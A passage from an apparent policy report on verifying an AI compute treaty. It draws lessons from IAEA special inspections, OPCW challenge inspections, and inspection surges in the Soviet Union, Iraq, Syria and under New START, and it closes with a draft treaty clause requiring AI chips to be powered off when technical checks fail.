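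That explanation does not cover the states that worried the agency most. None of the eight states that UNIDIR lists as having breached their safeguards obligations had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. Syria had none, so the agency could not have used complementary access there. Iran applied its protocol provisionally and stopped in 2021. A state that plans to cheat can stay out of the protocol or leave it, and the agency must then rely on special inspections.

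So the power has probably stayed unused for two reasons. Cooperative states give the agency what it wants in milder ways. The agency can expect uncooperative states to refuse, and North Korea showed that it can then lose the access it already has. The second reason matters more here, because a verifier most needs a surge of inspections when it cannot count on cooperation. A request is politically risky even though it comes from the agency, which spares states from accusing each other, as they must to obtain a challenge inspection.

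Complementary access would be a less provocative model for an AI treaty than special inspections, but it is not designed for large numbers of visits. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from an American national laboratory, quotes the protocol's rule that the agency shall not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify what states declare. Inspectors choose particular places for particular reasons. If every AI chip had the same flaw, the verifier would need to inspect all the large sites, including those of states that nobody suspected.

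Neither of the IAEA's tools would give an AI compute treaty what it needs. The treaty would need its own rule that if a technical check failed, the verifier would automatically be entitled to a stated number of extra inspections in every country. Because every country would face these inspections, letting inspectors in would not look like an admission of guilt. A state could still refuse, but its refusal would stand out.

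### The Board's demands on Iran in 2026

Recent events in Iran have not revived the special inspection. In June 2026, the Board declared that information and access in Iran were "essential and urgent", as Newsday reported. This is the wording of paragraph 18, which the Board had used against North Korea. A resolution published by the IAEA (2026) demands all the access the agency needs to verify Iran's inventories and the design of its facilities. On 9 September, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). News accounts of these decisions do not mention a special inspection.

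A special inspection would add little at most of the sites in dispute. Special inspections are meant to get inspectors into places beyond their routine access, but Iran is keeping them out of declared facilities they already have a right to enter, and a second legal right would not get them in.

The Board was also more divided than in 1993. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) gives the September vote as 23 in favour and three against, with eight abstentions. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that, two months later, the referral had not restored access to the disputed sites and the agency was encouraging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return.

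## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter on paper than the rules for IAEA special inspections, which set no deadline for a state to agree. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and most steps have a deadline in hours.

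Yet Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, urged the United States to request the first one. Neither account covers the years since 2020.

### Five days from notice to entry

A state that wants a challenge inspection sends its request at the same time to the Executive Council, the 41 governments that oversee the treaty from day to day, and to the director-general of the OPCW, whose inspectors would do the work. The request must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an international airport) and the suspected violation, and include all appropriate information behind the suspicion.

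The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all Council members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, points out that an absent member in effect helps the inspection go ahead. This could matter because many of the diplomats worked from Brussels and might not reach The Hague in time.

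The timetable comes from Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The table shows the latest time for each step if the site is undeclared and the host state uses every hour available.

| Hours after the team lands | Latest point for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
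| 24 | Talks at the airport about the site's perimeter end |
| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and takes over watching the exits |
| 108 | The host's version of the perimeter becomes final if there is still no agreement, and the host must give access |
| 192 | The inspection ends, 84 hours after access began |

The 12 hours' notice and the 108 hours after landing let the host lawfully keep inspectors out of the buildings for five days after learning where they want to go. The delay from the request itself has no fixed limit, because the team only has to arrive in the minimum time possible. According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense regards the 108 hours as an absolute right, although others dispute this. Even a government that supports challenge inspections might use all 108 hours.

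Declared sites have a faster track. The host must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and for most declared sites the briefing before entry is limited to three hours. Inspectors would be inside within 27 hours of landing, or 39 hours after the shortest permitted notice. An AI treaty could use this track for a surge, since most of the data centers would already be on its register, but 39 hours is ample time to delete training logs.

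### What the host may keep from the inspectors

Until the inspectors reach the perimeter, the host can keep the record of departing vehicles. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered such records "utterly lacking in credibility". Once at the perimeter, the inspectors may check departing vehicles, but not private cars or people on foot. During one trial inspection of a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums, so anyone in another vehicle could have driven off with incriminating documents. In a data center, an employee could carry out a saved model on a pocket-sized drive or send it out over the network.

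The host may also propose a different perimeter, but the Convention requires it to include the whole of the requested area. Greengarden expects that Syria would have proposed a much narrower one, which the Convention would not have allowed. A host has more to gain from a wider perimeter, which would keep inspectors further from a sensitive building while they wait for access and provide more places to hide things.

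The two sides negotiate managed access inside the perimeter. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, or limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also limit how many buildings inspectors can enter, with the inspectors choosing which ones at random. The host may not use these measures to conceal a violation, and it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion.

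The measures that the Convention allows a host to take include covering computers and logging them off. Even then, inspectors at a chemical plant can take samples from the pipes. An AI treaty that copied this list would give the host a legal argument for covering or logging off the machines that the inspectors had come to examine.

The 84 hours run continuously and can be extended only if the host agrees. A fictional case prepared for Tucker's workshop used 30 inspectors for a large chemical complex, and the participants expected each inspector to spend eight hours in every 24 on active inspection, which gives 840 person-hours in total. In the worked case of a site with 100,000 AI chips, examining a sample of 300 takes 600 person-hours, so such a team could finish the sample within the limit. The remaining 240 person-hours would allow an average of fewer than three people on duty at a time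 to watch the exits and do everything else.

Afterwards the inspectors report what they found and how well the host cooperated. The Council considers whether the host has violated the treaty. It must also address any concern that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council must examine whether it should pay some of the cost.

### Accusations without requests

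In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of still producing chemical weapons and of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Iran denied it. In January 2002 John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called challenge inspections an indispensable tool, but no request had followed by the time of Tucker's workshop that May. Cuba had also accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay without requesting an inspection.

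Britain acted similarly after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018. Its official statements alluded to an undeclared Russian programme. But, as Trapp notes, it investigated the attack as a crime at home and never formally raised the programme at the OPCW as a treaty violation.

Syria was the most obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. It joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and an international mission then removed the stockpile that Syria had declared. By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks. On 7 April 2018, an attack on the rebel-held town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons, including a research centre at Barzah.

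Greengarden argues that the United States, Britain and France should have requested a challenge inspection instead of launching the strikes. They were sure enough of their intelligence to fire 76 missiles at Barzah, so they could have given the inspectors its coordinates. The request would probably have survived a vote in the Council. Blocking an inspection takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes, so 11 members can prevent it, and Greengarden counts at least 12 that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes.

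The OPCW investigated Syria without a challenge inspection. In 2014 its director-general set up two teams with the Syrian government's agreement, one to investigate reported attacks and one to look for gaps in Syria's declaration. The first, the Fact-Finding Mission, travelled to Syria after the Douma attack, but explosives, poor security and a hostile crowd kept it out of the town for almost a week. It concluded that a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine had been used as a weapon, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

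A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations had blamed Syrian forces for some earlier attacks before Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) describes an April 2020 report in which the OPCW blamed Syria for two sarin attacks in 2017, three years after Syria's declared stockpile was destroyed.

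These investigations established a good deal without a challenge inspection. However, Trapp points out that the members had negotiated detailed rules for challenge inspections but not for the teams of 2014, which depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. This allowed both governments to attack the teams' methods. They disputed the choice of laboratories and witnesses for the Douma report, among many other things.

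### Why states have held back

A government may not want to request an inspection if doing so could reveal its intelligence sources. Greengarden cites Tucker's suggestion that this is why the United States never requested one in Iran. In Syria, victims had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks, but these would not have removed the problem, because a request has to identify a site and a video of an attack does not show where the weapons came from. That information might come from an informer or an intercepted call. Bombing a site also reveals that a government suspects it, but a request may have to explain why.

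The accuser also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. At Barzah this was a serious possibility, because the two most recent OPCW inspections had found no sign of a violation. Another clean result would have made it harder to justify bombing the site. Greengarden replies that one clean inspection proves little and that a state may request as many as it likes. The treaty sets no limit, but each clean report would make the next request look more like an abuse. Tucker thinks inspectors are unlikely to find chemical munitions and might instead find a pattern of discrepancies, which the accused state's allies could dispute.

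Fear of retaliation is harder to dismiss than Greengarden suggests. Greengarden expects that if Syria had responded by demanding inspections of American sites, the Council would have blocked the demand as frivolous. But that would have taken 31 votes, the same threshold that makes a genuine request so hard to block. Syria's allies would have needed only 11 members to oppose the block, abstain or stay away. Greengarden also suggests that several countries make the request together, so that no single one attracts the blame. This might help, although Syria could have retaliated against more than one of them.

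A five-day delay helps a cheating government more with some chemicals than with others. Greengarden mentions a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi village more than four years after an air attack, so a government could not count on cleaning up a sarin plant in time. Chlorine cylinders are easier to move, and because chlorine has lawful uses, a government could account for any that inspectors found. AI computing is closer to the chlorine case, or even harder to inspect, because a past training run leaves no known trace on the chips.

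Consultation is cheaper and less insulting than an inspection. A state that receives a request for clarification from another member must answer within ten days. China, Iran and Russia have argued that members must exhaust such consultations before they request an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the Chemical Weapons Convention supports its position, saying that states "should, whenever possible" try to clarify matters first, without limiting their right to request an inspection. According to Trapp, the cooperative methods worked reasonably well before the attacks in Syria, though sometimes slowly. Their availability probably explains why members did not use challenge inspections for late or incomplete declarations, but it cannot explain why nobody requested one in Syria after years of unsatisfactory answers.

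Trapp gives two further reasons why governments did not request a challenge inspection in Syria. They seem to have thought a formal request too risky politically, and a badly handled inspection could have discredited the procedure. Syria might have refused the inspection, and the treaty would then have failed publicly at its first real test. Leaving the procedure unused at least preserves some of its credibility.

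The Council had also created a special inspection right for Syria in 2013. Under it, the OPCW had to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian chemical weapons programme, unless the director-general thought this unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not vote to stop such an inspection. No member used this right either, which suggests that fear of losing a vote was not the main obstacle. A member would still have had to name a site and take responsibility for the accusation.

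### Whether an unused power can deter

Supporters of challenge inspections can reply that the right to request one may deter violations even if nobody uses it. Bolton described the inspections as a deterrent as well as a way of finding facts. A government considering a secret nerve agent plant has to take into account that a defector might reveal it and that inspectors might arrive within days. If the government abandons the plan for that reason, nobody will ever request an inspection.

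Non-use alone doesn't show whether the power to request a challenge inspection deters anyone. Better evidence would be documents or testimony showing that a government had cancelled, moved or reduced a programme because it feared an inspection. An example of a state hurriedly correcting its declaration after another threatened to request an inspection would also help. Neither Trapp nor Greengarden gives an example of either.

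Syria is evidence that the prospect of a challenge inspection does not deter violations, at least by a government that is fighting for survival and has a powerful ally. It kept using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty and became subject to challenge inspections. Each attack that led to no inspection request also gave other governments reason to think they would be safe.

Suppose a violator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will request an inspection, and a 50 percent chance that inspectors would then find the evidence. The risk of exposure is 2.5 percent. Perfect inspectors would raise it only to 5 percent, but it would rise to 50 percent if a request were certain. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether other governments seem willing to request an inspection. Greengarden quotes Tucker's warning that the longer the power to request inspections remains unused,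 the more politically charged a request becomes and the more proof the accuser will need.

Challenge inspections may deter governments from building large, permanent secret plants, which are hard to empty in five days, even if they do not deter them from filling cylinders with commercial chlorine. A similar power in an AI treaty might be more effective at deterring a hidden data center with 100,000 chips than a forbidden training run on declared chips.

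### Practice inspections

By 2002, countries including Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial challenge inspections, some with OPCW staff. Tucker considers the trials useful but limited, because they used teams of only about ten people and a large site could need many more.

The British trials led John Walker of the Foreign Office to conclude that inspectors can have some form of access to even the most sensitive building if the hosts prepare carefully. When hosts were too helpful, however, inspectors suspected that someone was steering them. In another British exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer tried so hard to collect intelligence that the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

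Other exercises revealed practical weaknesses. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard. Some of the least informative briefings were at American military sites. The OPCW had no aircraft and found charter flights too expensive, so it relied on commercial airlines. In the workshop's fictional case, the two airlines flying to the country could carry a combined total of only 20 inspectors a day, so a team of 30 could not arrive together. The workshop suggested sending a small advance party to begin the talks and watch the exits.

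Greengarden draws on a 2011 OPCW exercise whose organisers considered an uncooperative host the most likely scenario. A state might obstruct inspectors because it had something to hide, or because it was innocent and felt insulted. In either case, agreeing on the perimeter would be among the hardest parts of the inspection.

The later missions to Syria were a better test of how quickly the OPCW could adapt. Trapp finds that it learned fast, with help from UN staff who already knew the country. But it had to rehire former inspectors who had reached the end of their permitted service, and it paid for the missions largely from voluntary contributions. An AI verifier would face similar staffing and funding problems. It would also need skills in computer forensics, which the OPCW did not recruit for in 2002.

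### A surge that accuses nobody

By 2019 the OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections. None was a challenge inspection, which a state requests when it suspects another of violating the convention. States seem far more willing to accept inspections that imply no accusation. If a shared chip flaw automatically triggered inspections of every large site that used the affected chips, no state would have to accuse another.

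Syria provides a closer comparison. The 2013 inspection right required a member to name a site, and none did. In November 2016 the Council itself ordered inspections of Barzah twice a year until further notice. These went ahead because no member had to request each one. The two arrangements differed in other ways, and the Council's order was hardly neutral, because it responded to investigators' reports on chemical attacks in Syria. Still, the difference in outcomes supports writing the trigger for inspections into the treaty.

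The first Barzah inspection also shows that a host that cannot refuse an inspection outright can still delay and restrict it. On 19 January 2017, the OPCW told Syria that inspectors would visit on 29 January. Syria postponed the visit on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice. They did not inspect every area, although the Council had demanded unfettered access to all the buildings. A host could delay and restrict automatically triggered inspections in the same way unless the treaty also set short deadlines and specified exactly what the host may conceal from inspectors.

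If every state were already receiving inspectors, most of the political reasons for not using challenge inspections would no longer apply. No government would have to justify a suspicion, so none would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. States would also have little reason to retaliate, though one state's delays might encourage others to delay too.

Part of the intelligence problem would remain, because someone has to establish that the check is broken. If academic researchers publish the flaw, as they did with server processors in 2025, triggering the surge is straightforward. But an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it for spying on rivals, since reporting it would start the surge and probably lead to a repair. A treaty could reduce its dependence on governments by letting independent researchers submit evidence of a flaw directly to the verifier.

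Governments might also agree to wait for a software fix rather than admit hundreds of inspectors. The drafters could make that harder by borrowing the voting rule for challenge inspections, so that the surge goes ahead unless three quarters of the members vote to stop it. In a treaty between two countries, both would have to agree to stop it.

A flaw might affect some countries more than others. If only Chinese data centers used the flawed chip, the automatic surge would send inspectors only to China, and Beijing might well regard that as an accusation. Even if every chip had the flaw, the country with the most data centers would have to admit the most inspectors. Both sides would find the trigger easier to accept if they had similar numbers of sites, or if the treaty required some inspections of each side whichever chip had failed.

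The risk that a cheat will move the evidence would increase. A challenge inspection gives one site as little as 12 hours' notice. Announcing a shared flaw would warn every operator in the world at once, and in the worked case, those inspected last would have about four weeks to get rid of evidence without having to delay the inspectors.

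## Three surges that took place: the Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria

An automatic surge would have to reach hundreds of sites within weeks. Inspectors have come close to this at least three times. In 1988, American teams counted Soviet missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. In October 2013, the OPCW and the UN began dismantling Syria's declared chemical weapons programme.

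| | Soviet Union, 1988 | Iraq, 2002–2003 | Syria, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Five and a half months, starting without an inspectorate | Nearly three years to build a roster, then 19 days | A standing OPCW inspectorate, then four days |
| Inspectors | 200, in teams of up to ten | 84 in late February, besides the IAEA's | Part of a joint mission of about 100 people |
| Sites visited | 129 | 411, and 148 by the IAEA | 21 of 23 declared |
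| Period | 60 days | 16 weeks | First month |
| Access | Declared sites, within nine hours of naming one | Any site, without notice | Declared sites, and others that a member named |

In each case, inspectors quickly confirmed much of what the host had declared but had far more trouble showing that the declaration was complete.

### Counting Soviet missiles

The INF Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles. From 1 July 1988, each side had 60 days to visit the sites the other had declared and record what was there. The United States had no inspectorate when it won the right to inspect. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), an official history, describes how the Americans built one.

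President Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. A planning group had recommended placing it in the Department of Defense, which had 3.3 million people. The government's arms control agency had 188 and would probably have had to borrow staff from the department. About 40 people moved into an empty office in Washington on 8 February. By mid-March they had picked 200 inspectors, the most the treaty allowed the United States to have on its list of inspectors at one time. Most came from the armed forces, which already employed missile specialists, former attachés in Moscow and Russian linguists.

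The agency's director, Roland Lajoie, had no time for a full training programme. He interviewed every team chief himself and looked above all for people whose judgment he could trust, because a team inside the Soviet Union would have to settle disputes on the spot. From 7 April, the teams held mock inspections at all 31 American sites that the treaty covered. Two of Lajoie's colonels wanted to postpone them because several team chiefs were unavailable, but he refused. That spring, Soviet and American delegations also settled more than a hundred practical questions, such as aircraft call signs and which measuring tools inspectors could bring.

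A verifier of AI compute could easily copy the mock inspections. American and Chinese inspectors could each practise in their own country's data centers before either government admitted foreign inspectors.

The Federation of American Scientists' online copy of part of the history, *First American Inspections*, describes the procedure. The United States gave 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, without saying where it would go. The first team landed in Moscow on 1 July, waited the required four hours, and named an SS-20 missile base in Byelorussia as the site it would inspect. Its Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team there, whereas a host can take five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

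According to the Federation of American Scientists, the base commander spent about an hour briefing the team with a diagram of the missiles, launchers and support buildings. The inspectors searched the whole base in about eight of their permitted 24 hours. Both team leaders then signed a report of the inspectors' counts. An American officer told the Los Angeles Times that the purpose was "basically to count and record" (*Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*).

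By the end of August, American teams had carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites, and Soviet teams had carried out 31. The Federation of American Scientists puts the total for both sides at 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items, or about 53 per inspection, while a site in the worked case has 100,000 chips. If each of the 114 American inspections had used ten people for the full 24 hours, they would have taken about 27,000 person-hours on site. Examining the sample of chips in the worked case takes 120,000 person-hours.

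The treaty required inspectors to enter the Soviet Union through Moscow or Ulan-Ude, a city in eastern Siberia, and the US Air Force flew 85 missions to the two cities in 60 days. So many of the agency's 120 staff were abroad that fewer than 15 sometimes remained in Washington, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*.

The inspectors could work quickly because they knew what a forbidden object looked like. At six Soviet sites, a specialist team randomly picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of associated equipment of each type and measured them. Every later team used those dimensions as its standard.

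A factory at Votkinsk caused more difficulty. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a similar-looking stage. Between occasional visits, the factory could have sent out banned missiles disguised as permitted ones, so the treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates around the clock for up to 13 years. Permitted and forbidden AI training also look alike from outside, so continuous presence is a better precedent than the 60-day count. But inspectors at the gates of a data center would not see a finished model leave through a cable, as they could see a missile leave Votkinsk.

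Lajoie told an interviewer that September that the treaty was not "an anytime/anywhere regime", and its limits soon became obvious. In March 1990, East Germany admitted having 24 undeclared SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty banned, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that the Soviet Union had given 24 each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria two years before signing the treaty. American teams had inspected only declared sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988.

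According to a later report in the Los Angeles Times (1990), Moscow had declared 239 SS-23s, and the American agency confirmed that all of them had been destroyed. The 72 in allied hands were nearly a quarter of the known total. Some American officials thought the missiles had somehow got lost, and it was not obvious what Moscow stood to gain. Inspectors could count every missile at the declared sites correctly and still miss those in another country. A state that expected an AI agreement could likewise send chips to a friendly country before the first count.

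### Returning to Iraq

Of the three cases, Iraq comes closest to a surge after a failed check, because inspectors had to make up for years without monitoring. They had left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Security Council created a new inspectorate a year later, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). It dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear questions.

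While UNMOVIC could not enter Iraq, it trained people. By November 2002, it had a roster of 267 experts, including support staff, according to its *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). A basic course that autumn lasted less than five weeks, and the next less than three. Both were much shorter than the IAEA's six-month course for new inspectors, but UNMOVIC's trainees already had relevant expertise.

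On 8 November, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to enter any site immediately and without conditions. The first 11 UNMOVIC inspectors arrived on 25 November and began work two days later, almost a month ahead of the Council's deadline, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, part of the British inquiry into the war. The inquiry adds that most visits in the first six weeks were meant to familiarise inspectors with the sites and inspection techniques. If an AI surge lasted only 30 days, a similar familiarisation period would take up all of it.

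By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 staff in Iraq, of whom 84 were inspectors. They had eight helicopters and some 35,000 tamper-proof tags and seals, but the surveillance cameras were still in Cyprus. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) describes more than 550 inspections, all without notice. Iraq admitted the inspectors promptly in virtually every case, and they saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

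UNMOVIC's inspectors established a new baseline at sites inspected before 1998 by recording what each building contained and checking the equipment their predecessors had tagged. They also found a few empty chemical munitions. Iraq had declared two new types of missile, and a panel of experts concluded that one could fly farther than the permitted 150 km. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to start destroying those missiles by 1 March.

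Inspectors made much less progress on the weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own in 1991. No inspector had watched, and Iraq could produce few records. Iraq later proposed a technical method for measuring how much liquid it had poured away in 1991, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that the results would mean much. Even unrestricted access to a disposal site could not replace the missing records of what had gone into it. An AI verifier would face the same problem with a company that claimed to have deleted a forbidden model.

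UNMOVIC had access to buildings but could not get credible interviews, which might have helped. It asked 28 people to speak without an Iraqi observer present, and at first they all declined. Three changed their minds after Iraq promised to encourage private interviews. But by the end of February, no one was willing to talk without a tape recorder or an Iraqi witness unless Iraq had nominated them.

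In total, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148. But UNMOVIC's list of unresolved issues was no shorter than before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. In June 2003, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of continued weapons programmes. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) also reports that he warned against concluding either that weapons existed or that they didn't when they were merely unaccounted for.

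The IAEA reached a firmer conclusion. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. By then the agency had a large standing team for Iraq, and the old programme had been gone since the early 1990s.

The size of the hidden activity probably also mattered. Sellström, in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, observes that inspectors can fairly easily find work that needs large, cumbersome facilities. A nuclear weapons programme usually needs them. But the UN body Sellström worked for in the 1990s also had to worry about a handful of missiles filled with nerve agent or anthrax, because even those would have been militarily significant. It spent eight years in Iraq and could never guarantee that none were left.

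Military pressure helped inspectors gain access to Iraq's sites, but war then ended that access. Kelley attributes Iraq's extensive cooperation in 2003 to a futile attempt to delay an invasion. According to a United Nations summary, UNMOVIC suspended its inspections on 18 March because the Secretary-General had decided to withdraw all UN staff. The invasion began within days. By October, the American-led search team had reported finding no weapons of mass destruction.

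The inspectors were right not to claim that they had found anything, but their results were not conclusive enough to satisfy governments that already suspected Iraq. A surge of inspections at AI data centers could leave the parties in a similar position, especially if inspectors could report only that they had found no evidence of a forbidden training run.

### One month in Syria

The OPCW already employed inspectors when it received its task in Syria. On 27 September 2013, five weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, its Executive Council and the UN Security Council ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. They had a month to visit all 23 declared sites, and Syria had until 1 November to destroy its equipment for making the chemicals and filling munitions with them.

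Inspectors reached 21 of the sites that month, during a civil war. The other two were too dangerous to visit, but Syria said it had moved their equipment to places inspectors could check. On 31 October, the OPCW announced that Syria had disabled all the declared equipment. According to Sellström, the inspectors had by then found 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, while some experts believed Syria had about 1,000 tonnes of the main types. Removing the chemicals took until the following June.

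The work went quickly partly because the task was narrow. Syria had to say where its equipment was, and the inspectors had to confirm that it no longer worked. A mixing vessel cut in half is easy to recognise and hard to repair. A surge could achieve something similar with AI chips if the agreement required destroying them, or if inspectors disconnected them from power and sealed them. This would be harder if the chips had to stay in use.

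Sellström writes that all *known* elements of Syria's chemical weapons capability had been dismantled by the middle of 2014. In April 2017, a sarin attack struck the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the joint investigation, which Sellström advised, held the Syrian government responsible. The government must have kept some sarin or its ingredients, or made more, so the successful month in 2013 had not established that Syria had given up everything.

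The OPCW's own checks also suggested that Syria's declaration was incomplete. By early 2025, its team had raised 26 issues with Syria and resolved only seven. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, several times the number Syria had declared. The original inspectors had done their job well, but that job was mainly to check a list Syria had written.

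### What made the inspectors fast

Having trained people available shortened the preparation more than anything else. The OPCW needed four days because it had a permanent staff, and UNMOVIC needed 19 days because it had a roster. The American agency had neither. It could order suitable people to transfer from other parts of a very large organisation, but it still took five and a half months to reach the first Soviet base.

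Later investigations in Syria lost time because they had no standing staff. Sellström's joint investigation ran from August 2015 to November 2017 under two successive mandates. It had no permanent, trained personnel, so it took a long time to become functional under each mandate. Sellström estimates that it worked effectively for no more than about six months each time, which is less than half of its total time.

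An AI verifier would start without any of these advantages, and no government could order a chipmaker's engineers to report for duty, which is how Lajoie's agency recruited officers. The verifier could build a roster like UNMOVIC's, but the roster would have to list many more people than the verifier planned to deploy. UNMOVIC had trained 380 people by the time it had 84 inspectors in Iraq, or about four and a half per inspector. At that ratio, the 670 inspectors in the worked case would require a roster of about 3,000. This probably overstates the need, because the 380 included headquarters and support staff, but a roster of 670 would be too small if anyone was ill, busy or unacceptable to the host.

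Rosters also need somebody to maintain them. UNMOVIC's final list had 350 experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*, and the commission hoped that the world would find a way to preserve what it had built. The Security Council ended the commission's mandate in 2007. A neglected roster of AI inspectors would lose its value faster, because each generation of chips replaces the last within a few years.

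A list of declared sites is easier to provide. The American teams knew the location of every declared Soviet site before they left home, and they had official diagrams to compare with what they saw. An AI treaty with a register of chips and data centers would give its inspectors much the same information. Such a list speeds up inspections but can leave things out, as the SS-23s in East Germany and the later findings in Syria showed.

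AI inspectors would have recognisable objects to look for only if the agreement limited hardware. Their task would then be roughly like that of the teams that counted missiles, although with far more items. If the agreement limited training, they would have no precedent, because inspectors in the three surges never had to examine equipment that the host was allowed to keep using and work out what it had done several months earlier.

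Iraq and Syria let inspectors in because they were weaker states under threat of attack. No one could credibly threaten the United States or China in that way, and a threat serious enough to open their data centers might well start the war that the agreement was meant to make less likely. The Soviet Union let inspectors in because the treaty also removed American missiles and allowed the Soviets to inspect them. An AI agreement between rivals could offer the same bargain.

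The Soviet Union had declared 130 sites and the United States only 31, so Soviet bases received almost four times as many inspections. Moscow accepted this imbalance as part of a treaty it considered worthwhile overall. A country with more data centers than its rival might therefore accept more inspectors, provided it agreed to the arrangement before anything went wrong.

### When inspection is the check that fails

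Reciprocity also supported inspections under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried, and up to eight were at other sites. Both countries regularly received each other's inspectors for nine years, even as relations deteriorated over Ukraine.

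The two governments stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Neither had accused the other of anything, and both expected to start again. When the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions on flights and visas prevented its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without another inspection, by which time each side had missed roughly 100.

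Satellites could still count missile silos, submarines and bombers during those six years, but they could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. Inspectors had been responsible for providing that information, and nobody had another method ready. An AI agreement could have the same problem if inspectors were the backup for every other check. Satellites can show that a data center exists and perhaps that its cooling system is running, but they reveal very little about the work its chips are doing.

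Each side needed only a few teams to fill New START's small quota. A surge would be more vulnerable to the same kind of disruption because it would require hundreds of people to cross borders at short notice. An epidemic, closed airspace or a visa dispute could stop it when the parties had already lost their technical check. The two failures might also be linked, because a state that had secretly exploited a flaw in the chips would have a reason to prolong any interruption to travel. It could cite public health or equal treatment without admitting to a violation.

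The treaty could reduce this risk by specifying how inspections continue when travel stops. It might require each side to keep some inspectors near the other's largest data centers at all times, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, and to extend their visas automatically if replacements could not come. These inspectors would be too few to examine every site, but they could watch the seals and meters at the largest ones until the borders reopened.

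## A draft AI treaty: chips switched off under inspection

A treaty can require AI chips to be switched off when a technical check fails and inspectors cannot replace it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November, includes such a rule in its draft treaty. Under Article VII(3), if the treaty's technical body finds that current methods cannot give enough assurance about how AI hardware is being used, operators must power the hardware off. Inspectors, or another method the body approves, must continually confirm that it stays off.

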